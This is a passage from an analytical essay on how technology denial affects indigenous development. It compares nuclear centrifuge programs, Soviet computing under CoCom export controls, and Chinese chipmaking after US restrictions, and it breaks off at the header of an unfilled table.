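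Hymans blames management for the decline. Building a bomb requires large numbers of scientists and technicians to do careful work for years, and they do it best when political leaders respect their professional judgement. In states with weak institutions, leaders can interfere freely and often do. He finds other explanations useful but insufficient, including the leaders' determination, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances, military threats and money. Lack of nuclear experience doesn't explain the decline either, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started when the field was new, while most later states already had a research reactor.

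Denial could also explain part of it. The United States and other suppliers tightened their nuclear export rules after India's test in 1974, as the later projects were starting. Hymans's comparison of dates can't separate the effect of those rules from the effect of bad management. The two may have worked together, since denial does more harm to a laboratory whose staff can't organize a substitute. Kemp makes a similar concession about Libya and possibly Iraq, where he thinks technology barriers made internal weaknesses worse.

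The 25 months in Kemp's study and the 17 years in Hymans's are hard to compare because they measure different things. Kemp timed the development of a centrifuge, mostly by engineers in industrialized countries. Hymans's figure is for whole weapons projects, and the later ones were mostly in poorer or more troubled states. A small, competent team might develop a centrifuge in two years while its government takes decades to complete the rest of the weapons project.

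### Help that speeds a program up and help that slows it down

Statistical studies conflict on whether foreign assistance helps countries acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that had received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than countries that had not. Kroenig counts help with designing a weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants as sensitive assistance. Alexander Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* (2013) argues that assistance can impede a program, because plans and equipment do not supply the practical knowledge that engineers gain by solving problems themselves.

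The two address slightly different questions. With outside help, a state can become more likely to get a bomb eventually and still take longer than a well-run program would have taken alone. Kroenig's comparison also has a selection problem, since suppliers may choose to help states that were likely to succeed anyway.

The centrifuge histories suggest that the results of foreign help depend largely on its type. Kemp judges that foreign assistance clearly sped up the development of a useful centrifuge capability only in South Africa and Iraq, where experienced German engineers gave sound technical advice. At least two experts from a German firm gave Iraq blueprints and know-how, and before the Gulf War Iraq planned to have 500 centrifuges running together by 1996. Khan's customers got incomplete drawings, second-hand machines and boxes of parts. Results were better when recipients had direct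 contact with people who had already done the work, as when Soviet specialists trained Chinese physicists and when Indian engineers worked on a French rocket engine.

Poor foreign help can displace a state's own work. If the help is bad enough, a supplier's refusal may benefit the state. According to Kemp, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all started their own centrifuge programs before they received foreign help, then came to depend on that help. India's space agency made a similar mistake when it relied on Russian rocket technology that never fully arrived.

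Kemp warns that if governments close the black markets, the next state to seek a bomb may stick with an indigenous program, which would be much harder to find. The United States did not learn of the Soviet Union's first large centrifuge plant until some 34 years after it opened, and it remained unsure about China's program for almost two decades. Khan's customers, by contrast, were dealing with a man whom intelligence agencies were already watching. A disproportionate share of what the United States knew about the Libyan program came from Libya's purchases, though the program still went undetected for about 16 years.

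His warning assumes that a state cut off from the black market can run a good program of its own. According to Hymans's evidence, many cannot, and losing a supplier may end their projects. Libya is the most likely example. Iran, by contrast, began with purchased centrifuges and later made thousands itself.

Suppliers can also threaten to withhold things other than nuclear technology. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can halt an existing program if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. Kemp agrees that pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on Washington for their security. Pressure did not work on Pakistan or Iran, even though their programs came to light early enough for other governments to disrupt their purchases.

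## Soviet and Russian computing: denial without catching up

The Soviet Union perfected the gas centrifuge that other countries later copied, but it could not keep up in computers. It seemed to have what a self-reliant computer industry needs, including good mathematicians and engineers, a government that could direct money and factories, and a home market with few foreign competitors. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, kept out many of the best foreign machines. Because these conditions seemed so favorable, the Soviet failure to keep up suggests that denial does not reliably produce self-reliance.

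### A good start, then semi-isolation

Soviet engineers began building their first computer, the MESM, in 1948 and had it working in 1951. It was the first electronic computer in continental Europe to store its program in memory, two years after Britain's EDSAC, the first machine of that type. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, considers these early machines evidence of substantial home-grown ability.

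The United States pulled ahead over the next decade, largely because American companies discovered that computers could do office work in addition to scientific calculations. Firms such as IBM already sold business machines, and their customers kept asking for better memory, printers and service. The Soviet Union had no such firms, and its planners saw little need for computers outside science and engineering.

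Goodman attributes much of the early lag to Soviet choices. The leadership wanted an independent capability in a strategic technology and kept its distance from the Western computer industry. It restricted its specialists' travel, and secrecy stopped much of what they learned abroad from spreading at home. The armed forces relied on the M-20, a vacuum-tube computer. Its transistorized successor appeared only in late 1964, and Goodman thinks the military could have had a better machine sooner if it had pressed for one.

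The BESM-6 was the best Soviet computer design of the 1960s. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as any other in Soviet serially produced computers. It was still much less powerful than the CDC 6600, the American machine that Washington refused to sell to France's weapons laboratory, and its slow memory and unreliable peripherals limited it further. *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), which draws on declassified Soviet archives, reports that in 1968 the Soviet Union made one twenty-second as many computers as the United States, with one sixty-fifth of the computing power.

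### The decision to copy IBM

IBM began delivering its System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, in 1965. Customers who outgrew one model could move to a larger one without rewriting their programs. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of these computers. Soviet computers mostly could not share programs or equipment. The nearest Soviet equivalent, the Ural-10 series, probably never reached 1,000 machines.

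Soviet officials considered three ways to catch up, according to Bodrova and colleagues. They could concentrate their resources on Soviet designs, buy the latest foreign machines and copy them, or license foreign machines and buy the documentation and equipment to make them. The radio industry ministry, which made most of the larger computers, argued that licensing was the cheapest and fastest option.

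They chose an option closer to copying. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's architecture, the instructions and data formats that programs rely on, for a new family of computers called Ryad. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, later the program's chief designer, recalls in computer-museum.ru's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that the embargo was central to the debate. Designers asked whether it made sense to copy a system when they had no reliable access to its documentation. The commission answered that an IBM-compatible computer could run software that IBM and its customers had already written. This argument was strong because the Soviet stock of software, as Dorodnitsyn reported in 1969, was about where the American one had been in 1960.

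A government decree of 30 December 1967 launched the program, but the argument continued. In 1969 B. I. Rameev, who was in charge of Ryad's software, proposed switching to an architecture similar to IBM's that was used by Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens. The two companies were ready to help, and their computers were easier to obtain. Most of the other designers objected because they had already done a lot of work on the IBM version and because IBM had better software, which they expected to get despite the embargo. In December 1969 ministers and senior scientists decided to keep the IBM architecture. Even under CoCom's restrictions, Soviet designers therefore had an offer of European help as an alternative to copying IBM or working alone, and they turned it down.

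Many Russian historians blame the 1967 decree for ending a promising line of Soviet computers. Their criticism has some basis on quality. The fastest model in the first Ryad family, from 1978, performed 700,000 operations a second, fewer than the BESM-6 of the previous decade (Kuzminskiy, 2023). But Bodrova and colleagues found that the decree planned new factories, new institutes and much higher output, rather than a shutdown of Soviet production. The gap was also already growing before the decree. In *How IBM Won* (2025), Bodrova and Kalinov conclude that Soviet leaders accepted in 1967 that earlier efforts to close it had failed, though they also fault the leaders for ignoring alternatives proposed by leading scientists.

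### What the copies achieved

Engineers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe designed their own circuits to carry out IBM's instructions, so the Ryad computers were not exact copies. Another CIA assessment of the program found that technical information from IBM, some public and some proprietary, helped the engineers more than IBM machines did. Much of that information was impossible to withhold because IBM had thousands of customers around the world. Several communist countries had legally bought smaller System/360 computers and could take part in IBM's main user group.

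The Soviet Union found it easier to get computer designs than to get factories to build the machines. In 1971 the radio industry ministry was supposed to produce 20 of the smallest Soviet Ryad model but made five. Soviet industry as a whole exceeded its 1971 plan for computing equipment by 14% in value, mainly by increasing deliveries of parts between factories in the same ministry and by making additional small computers for engineering calculations. The first Ryad model cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, an older Soviet computer that outperformed it. Six Ryads delivered to one ministry in 1972 stood unused, and officials complained that the manufacturer was supplying machines without software.

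Goodman explains how the planning system encouraged this. A computer factory's most important target was usually the number of processors it built, so it gave less attention to disk drives and printers, and hardly any to repairs. A manager who exceeded a target could expect a higher one the next year. One research institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating. The institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen.

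Ryad was still a big improvement. For the first time, many Soviet users had disk storage and printers that could produce Cyrillic text. Przhijalkovskiy, in the final part of his history, counts 16,919 Soviet and Bulgarian machines from 1970 to 1997, more than four times as many as the Minsk family, the most common earlier series. But the designers had given up any chance of overtaking IBM, because to stay compatible they had to wait for IBM's next generation and then reproduce it.

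### Smuggling and a factory from Japan

Soviet intelligence agencies also obtained Western technology illegally. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* circulated a US assessment from September 1985 that described a massive, well-organized campaign to acquire it. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* lists a semiconductor smuggling operation from 1977 to 1980 and the diversion of an American VAX computer in 1983. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied restricted computer-controlled machine tools and updated the software at the Soviet site. This was more useful than a smuggled machine alone because the suppliers' staff helped make the equipment work.

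CoCom and smuggling together encouraged the Soviet Union to acquire finished products. A stolen computer could solve an urgent problem or help a designer understand a circuit, but it did not reveal how to make millions of good chips. Officials met their target by obtaining the computer, while the domestic industry received no order and gained no practice.

Even when the Soviet Union acquired technology legally, it could not always use it. A Japanese company sold it a complete factory for making plated-wire memory, which stored data on magnetically coated wires. The company handed over the plant in Yerevan, Armenia, in December 1976, the year it stopped making such memory itself. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet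 metal, not the Japanese equipment.

### How far behind, and whether the gap grew

The Soviet Union fell behind mostly before 1970, judging by when comparable machines appeared. The first three rows of this table use Goodman's dates, and the rest use the CIA's.

| Technology | Western machine | Soviet machine | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
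| Large transistorized computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | About 6 years |
| Computer built with integrated circuits | RCA Spectra 70/45, late 1965 | Medium-sized machines, 1972–73 | About 7 years |
| Compatible family, first generation | IBM System/360 | Ryad-1 | 7–8 years |
| Compatible family, second generation | IBM System/370 | Ryad-2 | 7–8 years |
| Commercial supercomputer | Cray-1, 1976 | None by November 1984 | More than 8 years |

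Copying therefore seems to have stopped the mainframe lag from growing for a while, but did not reduce it. The CIA thought the real lag for ordinary users was about four years longer than delivery dates indicated, because Soviet machines were fewer, less reliable and worse value for money.

The Soviet Union lagged less in chips than in disk storage, where it was about ten years behind. The CIA estimated the lag at four to six years in microprocessors and three to five in memory chips, and several years more if production volume and quality were counted. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Low output made it harder to improve yield, the share of chips that work, since American manufacturers credited much of their progress in yield to making chips in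 huge numbers and finding out which steps ruined them.

The CIA expected the gap to widen slightly for the rest of the 1980s. Przhijalkovskiy's account of the Soviet side matches this forecast. By 1984 IBM and its Japanese competitors were using chips that packed many circuits together, which Soviet industry could not mass-produce. His institute set up a department to design such chips in 1983, but in May 1985 the minister split it off, and the two organizations began quarrelling. The first computer with the new chips appeared in 1988, but the factory chosen to make it refused, saying it lacked money and equipment.

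Computing was weaker than most Soviet technology. A 1983 US intelligence estimate, covered in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, judged that the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key military technologies. The Soviet Union was about five years behind in general, but as much as 15 years behind in some important areas of computing. The CIA also thought that the most important military projects had enough computers and that shortages mainly affected other users. If CoCom's purpose was to slow Soviet weapons programs, it was less successful than the lag in civilian computers suggests.

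### Did the controls cause the lag?

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) argue in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that the Soviet Union's internal failures did more harm than Western controls. Their study for the Hoover Institution reviews government documents, archives and earlier research on the Soviet Union, and applies the lessons to China. They report that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was large.

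One of the main sources for Levin and colleagues is Thane Gustafson's 1981 report for the Pentagon's research agency, which argued that the Soviet system could not make good use of the Western technology it had. They also draw on Stuart Macdonald's 1986 article on how poorly export controls stopped the flow of information, and on a 2015 study by Jon Lindsay and Tai Ming Cheung, who thought the Soviet Union had organized its research for imitation instead of innovation. Levin and colleagues add that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, but the Soviet Union did not close the gap in between.

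That evidence is useful but not conclusive. The controls were only partly relaxed, and Time reported that Washington blocked the sale of an advanced $13 million computer because it could be used in weapons. The Soviet Union also had to improve quickly just to keep the gap from widening, so it might have fallen further behind with no access at all. Levin and colleagues note that the United States denied less than 5% of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union in 1978, but companies had little reason to apply for licences that they expected officials to refuse. Gustafson was writing in 1981, too early to judge the tighter controls that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A later National Academies panel concluded that it was not yet possible to assess the latest changes to the controls.

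Some of the best evidence that denial mattered comes from the CIA report that blames the planned economy. It predicted that the Soviet Union could narrow a particular gap, at least temporarily, if it obtained complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan, as it had done before. If so, refusing to supply them helped keep such gaps wide. An Asia Times article compares the Soviet Union with China. The Soviet Union invested heavily in Zelenograd, its closed microelectronics city, and spied extensively, yet by the mid-1980s it was at least seven years behind in electronics. China faced much milder restrictions and used imported technology to build a large industry. But China was also letting in foreign companies and making consumer electronics for export, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of its economic policy.

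Eastern European countries are a closer comparison, because they also had planned economies and were subject to CoCom controls. Goodman thought that some of them were more capable in computing than the Soviet Union relative to their size, perhaps mainly because they had more contact with Western specialists. Isolation therefore probably slowed Soviet computing, but CoCom caused only some of that isolation, since the Soviet government also restricted travel and the exchange of information.

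The Soviet state already protected its computer manufacturers from foreign competition, so the CoCom embargo could add little protection. Customers had to take the computers they were allocated and had few ways to punish a factory for poor ones. The embargo brought the factories no new customers and made good equipment harder to buy, whereas in India an export refusal gave a small team a clear target and left it able to buy chips abroad.

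The planned economy would probably have left the Soviet Union behind in computing even without CoCom's export controls. It explains the unused Ryad computers, the poor metal at Yerevan and the quarrel over chip design, none of which depended on a foreign supplier. The controls probably added to the lag, most of all in chip production, where smuggled products were a poor substitute for working alongside an experienced manufacturer, but there is no good estimate of how many years they added.

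### Russia after the embargo

After 1991 Russians could buy Western computers much more freely, and the domestic industry collapsed. In 1986 the Soviet government had ordered three ministries to start making about a million personal computers compatible with IBM's. The main manufacturer, in Minsk, had made only 115,780 when production ended in 1997. Przhijalkovskiy blames the breakup of the Soviet Union, high inflation and competition from Western machines, which were better and above all more reliable. About 1,500 organizations replaced their IBM-compatible Ryads with cheap second-hand IBM mainframes, which could run some of the same software.

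Russia had also inherited only part of the Soviet industry, because some design centers and factories were in Belarus, Armenia and Lithuania. The last successful Ryad mainframe used chips from Vilnius, and production stopped in 1995 because Lithuania was now a foreign country and few Russian customers wanted large computers. A more powerful model needed dense Soviet-made chips, which became available only in 1993 or 1994. By then many of its designers had left, and the institute built only one.

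These events show that decades of indigenization had not produced computers that customers would choose once they had an alternative. They do not prove that the embargo had been keeping a healthy industry alive, because Russia lost its suppliers, its state orders and its protection from imports within a few years, and any one of those losses could have closed a computer factory.

Russian engineers continued to design processors, notably the Elbrus and Baikal lines, but had the more advanced ones made in Taiwan. Export controls ended that arrangement after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian chipmaking was already weak, because the country had lost most of its computer industry a quarter of a century earlier. Russia had designers, but too few customers to pay for advanced factories at home, and little need for such factories while Taiwan made its chips. The controls may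 have created that need, but they also made the factory equipment harder to get. Western chips have kept reaching Russia through third countries. They can be used in weapons and other equipment, but like the Soviet Union's smuggled computers, they give domestic factories no orders or practice.

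## Chinese chipmaking after the cut-offs of 2015 to 2020

The Chinese government set up a national chip fund in September 2014. Five months later the United States put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its Entity List, and in 2019 it added Huawei. Unlike the Soviet Union, China could buy most of the machines for its chip factories abroad, and its electronics companies had to compete with foreign ones. The American controls applied to an industry that was already growing with foreign help, so it is hard to tell how much the controls changed its course.

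### Ambitions that came before the controls

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the chip industry. According to SEMI, an international association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, the guidelines called for Chinese factories to mass-produce chips at 28 to 32 nanometers by 2015 and at 14 to 16 nanometers by 2020. (Manufacturers label each process generation in nanometers. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, but they no longer match the size of any part of the chip.) SMIC, the country's leading contract manufacturer, began 14-nanometer production in late 2019, roughly on schedule, using imported machines.

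The guidelines were also meant to create customers. According to the trade association SIA (2025), they called on telecom and internet companies to choose "secure and reliable" hardware and software. In 2024 the chip fund raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) (Fortune, 2024), slightly more than its 2014 and 2019 rounds combined. This fits the idea that American pressure attracts state money, although the 2019 round was already 47% larger than the first.

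Sources disagree about the government's targets for chip self-sufficiency. Tiffert (2023) writes that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set targets of 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce, finds no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips in the plan. *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?* (Li, 2026) attributes the 70% goal to the five-year plan for 2020–25. These sources may be relying on different official documents.

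China fell far short of its 70% self-sufficiency target on any measure, but estimates of the shortfall vary widely. Goldman Sachs, cited by Li, calculated that domestic suppliers met about 14% of Chinese demand by value in 2024. All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs* gives around 33% for the same year, and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives about 30% for 2025. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, put the figure at 41.4% in 2022, up from 13% in 2013. Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable* reports that he still thought 70% was out of reach.

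Ownership probably explains part of the spread. The South China Morning Post's *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target* cites the research firm IC Insights, which found that factories in China made 15.7% of the chips sold there in 2019 by value, but companies headquartered in China accounted for only 6.1%. Foreign companies' plants in China made the rest of that output. Boullenois and colleagues describe how Beijing pressed foreign firms to move production to China. Such plants reduce imports but add much less to China's independent capability, because a foreign owner can withdraw its engineers or lose its government's permission to supply the plant.

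Chinese firms could gain ground without being cut off, as they did in memory chips. In 2015 China relied entirely on foreign companies for these chips. The government then backed new manufacturers, including YMTC, which makes the flash memory that stores files, and CXMT, which makes the working memory that processors use. By 2022 Chinese production covered 10% to 15% of the country's memory needs. The two firms made most of this progress while they could still buy American equipment. Boullenois and colleagues report that some analysts now doubt the firms can keep up without it.

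### The processors Intel could not sell

Tianhe-2, at the national supercomputer center in Guangzhou, was the world's fastest computer from 2013 to 2016. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built it with Intel processors and planned to upgrade it with newer ones. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship the parts. Intel applied, and the department refused, according to a company statement quoted by WikiChip.

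In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputer centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that officials believed NUDT's machines were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". The bureau would review licence applications for the four institutions case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial for the others added that day.

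In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the world rankings. It ran the standard test at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion arithmetic operations a second, nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. All of its 40,960 main processors were SW26010s, a Chinese design. The Chinese trade publication ijiwei presents the machine as China's answer to the embargo, writing that the ban boosted the country's efforts to build its own processors.

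The SW26010 processor was almost certainly in development before the ban. In a paper submitted to a Chinese journal on 9 October 2014, a team based mainly in Wuxi reported that it had finished designing a prototype chip with four management cores and 256 computing cores, the latter arranged in four groups of 64 (Zheng, Xu and colleagues 2015, *一种面向高性能计算的自主众核处理器结构*). The SW26010 has exactly the same arrangement. The paper does not use that name, but a coincidence is very unlikely.

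Intel had learned of the licence requirement only two months earlier, far too late for the requirement to have prompted the design. A related paper, *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015), reached its journal in November 2013, though the team revised it in October 2014 and may have added some of the results then. It describes a working prototype of the full 260-core design on reprogrammable chips, which engineers use to test a processor before manufacturing it.

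TaihuLight's builders also had long experience with such chips. The Sunway line began in 2006, and an earlier Sunway supercomputer with Chinese processors went into service in 2011. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, concluded that the embargo "probably didn't impact" TaihuLight's timetable. The Wuxi center wasn't on the 2015 list, and Washington added it only in April 2021, along with a Shanghai chip design center and Sunway Microelectronics (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

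Tianhe-2 is the better case for judging the refusal because it was the machine denied the new Intel chips. Feldman thought those chips would probably have taken it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. NUDT instead used a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000. Feldman (2017) reported in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* that each one had a peak speed of about 2.5 trillion operations a second, more than twice that of the 2013 Intel part it replaced but less than the roughly 3 trillion of the Intel part NUDT had wanted. By June 2018 the upgrade had raised Tianhe-2's measured speed from 33.9 to 61.4 petaflops, according to TOP500 (2018), a ranking of the world's supercomputers.

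The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by roughly two years. It may not have created the Chinese replacement, the Matrix-2000, since WikiChip reports that planning for the chip started before the ban. But the ban guaranteed the chip a place in a famous machine, when it might otherwise have remained a research project. The upgraded computer still used Intel's general-purpose processors alongside the Chinese accelerators.

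### Huawei loses its Taiwanese supplier

Huawei was a much larger target. It designed its own phone processors but relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make the most advanced ones. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which cut it off from many American components and from Google's phone software. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei because American rules covered foreign-made goods only if they contained enough American content, and TSMC's chips did not contain enough.

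The department closed that gap in May 2020. Its new rule required a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Almost every advanced factory used some, so the rule applied to TSMC even though neither it nor Huawei was American. In August the department extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, to prevent Huawei from buying substitutes. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei had stockpiled chips in the meantime, which kept some of its products on sale for a while.

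Huawei's phone business collapsed as its stockpiled parts ran down. It sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, and revenue from its consumer division fell by about half in 2021. Part of that drop came from losing Honor's revenue, but Huawei had sold the brand because it could not get enough parts for it.

In August 2023, just under three years after TSMC's last shipments to Huawei, the company released the Mate 60 Pro, whose main processor was made on SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometer process. The phone surprised many people in Washington who had expected the controls to keep Huawei out of advanced phones for longer. However, its processor came from an older manufacturing generation than the 5-nanometer TSMC chip in Huawei's flagship phone of October 2020.

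SMIC had described its first 7-nanometer version of the process to investors in early 2020, before the May rule, so its work was not simply a response to Huawei's needs. The rule made Huawei a customer for the process. Huawei would have had little reason to give SMIC its best phone chips while TSMC could make better ones, and without Huawei, SMIC would have had few Chinese buyers willing to pay for so difficult a process. Huawei's loss of TSMC probably sped up the use of SMIC's technology, although its development was already well advanced.

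Huawei's research spending is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it first appears. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) gives figures of RMB 59.6 billion for 2015, 101.5 billion for 2018, 131.6 billion for 2019 and 161.5 billion for 2022. Spending rose by about 70% from 2015 to 2018, but by only about 23% from 2019 to 2022. It jumped by 30% in 2019, the year of the listing. Even if that whole jump is counted as a response to the listing, average growth slowed from about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018 to 12% a year between 2018 and 2022.

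These totals are an imperfect measure of effort. Because Huawei's sales were falling, it had to spend a much larger share of its revenue on research to keep the total rising. The figures also combine chips with telecom networks, phones and software, and Huawei could have moved engineers between these areas without spending more.

In 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, credited American pressure with the growth of China's chip supply chain. Xu knows that supply chain better than almost anyone, but Huawei would benefit if Washington believed its controls were backfiring. His claim is mainly about Huawei's suppliers, so it can't be confirmed or refuted from Huawei's research budget. The output of chip factories and the orders received by their equipment suppliers are more relevant evidence.

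### How SMIC prints fine lines without EUV

A chip factory prints patterns with light, and the wavelength limits how close together it can put the lines. The distance from one line to the next is called the pitch. The smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

$$p = 2k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide an angle of light the lens can gather, and k₁ depends on how well the factory has tuned the process. It cannot go below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an NA of 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.28, which is close to the practical limit, they can print a pitch of about 80 nanometers. EUV machines have a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and, in the standard model, an NA of 0.33. Even with an easier k₁ of 0.4, they reach about 33.

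Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls have barred it from selling them to China. SMIC has to get the same result from DUV machines by multiplying the lines after it prints them. The usual method works like this:

1. The factory prints a set of lines at a pitch that the DUV machine can manage, say 80 nanometers, and etches them into a temporary material.
2. It coats the temporary lines with a thin, even film.
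3. It etches the film away from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line.
4. It removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the pitch is now 40 nanometers.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below, or repeats the process to reach 20 nanometers.
6. It makes further exposures to cut the long parallel lines into the shapes the circuit needs, and must align each cut with lines that may be only a few dozen atoms wide.

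In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report from a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor that SMIC's latest process, N+3, has a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nanometers. Halving the printed pitch once can't get below 40 nanometers, so SMIC has to divide it by three or four. An EUV machine could print lines at about a 32.5-nanometer pitch directly.

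N+3 has a tighter pitch than the 36 nanometers in Intel's most recent laptop chips, but Ahmad and Wagner themselves call this comparison cherry-picked. Transistor density also depends on the size and layout of the transistors, and Tom's Hardware reported that N+3 is 38% behind Intel's process in density. N+3 is roughly as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometer process that entered mass production in 2020. After its own teardown, the analysis firm TechInsights reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that the process was meaningfully denser than SMIC's earlier ones, but judged it well short of the 5-nanometer processes at TSMC and Samsung.

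SMIC has improved its 7-nanometer technology twice since 2022, when SemiAnalysis reported the first chips made with it. But Huawei's newest phones still have a less dense processor than the one TSMC made for Huawei in 2020.

### What the extra steps cost

Multiplying the lines adds coating, etching and cleaning steps each time, and every cut needs another exposure. Each added step slows production and can ruin chips. If every extra step spoiled 1% of the chips, 30 extra steps would reduce the number of usable chips by 26%.

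Higher wafer costs and lower yields multiply each other's effect on the cost of a working chip. If one factory gets 80 good chips from a wafer of 100, and a second spends 50% more on the same size of wafer but gets only 40, each working chip costs the second factory three times as much. These numbers are invented, as no reliable public figures exist for SMIC. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" but gave no figure. A teardown of a working chip can't show how many others SMIC threw away.

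Huawei can bear high chip costs for its phones because phone processors are small, which limits the losses from defects, and the price of an expensive phone can cover the waste. Government support may also hide some of the cost, since a chipmaker with state investors can sell at a loss for longer than an ordinary company. A phone on sale therefore proves that SMIC can make the chip, but not that it can do so economically.

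### New customers for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese makers of chip factory equipment struggled to find buyers before the controls. The 2014 guidelines had called for Chinese tools to enter production lines by 2015, but a new tool is risky for a factory because an unreliable machine can spoil wafers worth far more than the money saved by buying it. CSIS estimates that domestic firms held only 10% to 15% of the Chinese equipment market before the controls, despite years of state support, and attributes this to weak demand.

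According to the same article, that share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above an official target of 30%. Chinese firms did best in etching and thin-film deposition, where they supplied about 40% of the home market. One manufacturer, Naura, reportedly accounts for 60% of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometer lines. Factories that feared losing their foreign suppliers now had a reason to test Chinese machines and help the makers improve them. DUV multi-patterning probably increased this demand, because it uses many more etching and deposition steps than EUV.

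This is some of the best evidence that denial speeds up indigenization, because the money came before the customers did. The timing is less neat in estimates from China Securities, cited by Li, which show the domestic share rising fourfold, from 4.91% in 2018 to 19.92% in 2023. That period began before Huawei's listing and ended about a year after the broad controls of October 2022. The two series may define the market differently, so they cannot safely be combined to calculate an acceleration, but both show Chinese toolmakers gaining a lot of ground once Washington started to threaten supplies.

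The effects of the controls are harder to separate from those of the government's own orders. The State Council asked telecom operators to favor secure suppliers in 2014, and in 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told them to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS also reports that the government told companies to buy Chinese chips and tools even when foreign ones were better. Some buyers would have switched because of the orders alone, but Beijing might not have issued such demanding orders without the controls.

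Buyers also switched to Chinese suppliers for products that Washington had not restricted. CSIS found the shift most visible in ordinary chips made on older processes, which foreign firms could still sell. Buyers switched partly to protect themselves against future controls and partly to take advantage of better and cheaper Chinese chips.

CSIS also cites a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but this is weaker evidence of damage. The controls began in October, so they could have affected less than a quarter of that year's production. By 2025 output had reached a record 484.3 billion chips, 85% more than in 2020, according to the official count that Li reports. Because a simple power controller and an advanced processor each count as one chip, the increase mainly reflects growth in older technology.

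### Foreign machines in Chinese factories

Foreign toolmakers' sales in China can grow even as Chinese toolmakers gain market share. If the Chinese market doubled while the domestic share rose from 15% to 35%, foreign companies' sales would still rise by more than half. Many American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing, though more slowly than they would have if Chinese factories had not been designing out American equipment.

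SMIC's N+3 process still relies partly on foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed it with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. ASML can still sell older DUV machines to China, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. SMIC's current output therefore reflects its engineers' skill with foreign machines as much as China's ability to replace them. How long SMIC could keep making advanced chips without foreign supply would depend partly on its stock of spare parts, and nobody outside the company knows how large that is.

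Reports about Chinese progress often mix products that outsiders have examined with plans and anonymous accounts. The position in late 2026 looks like this:

| Technology | In use or on sale | Announced or planned | Reported but unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
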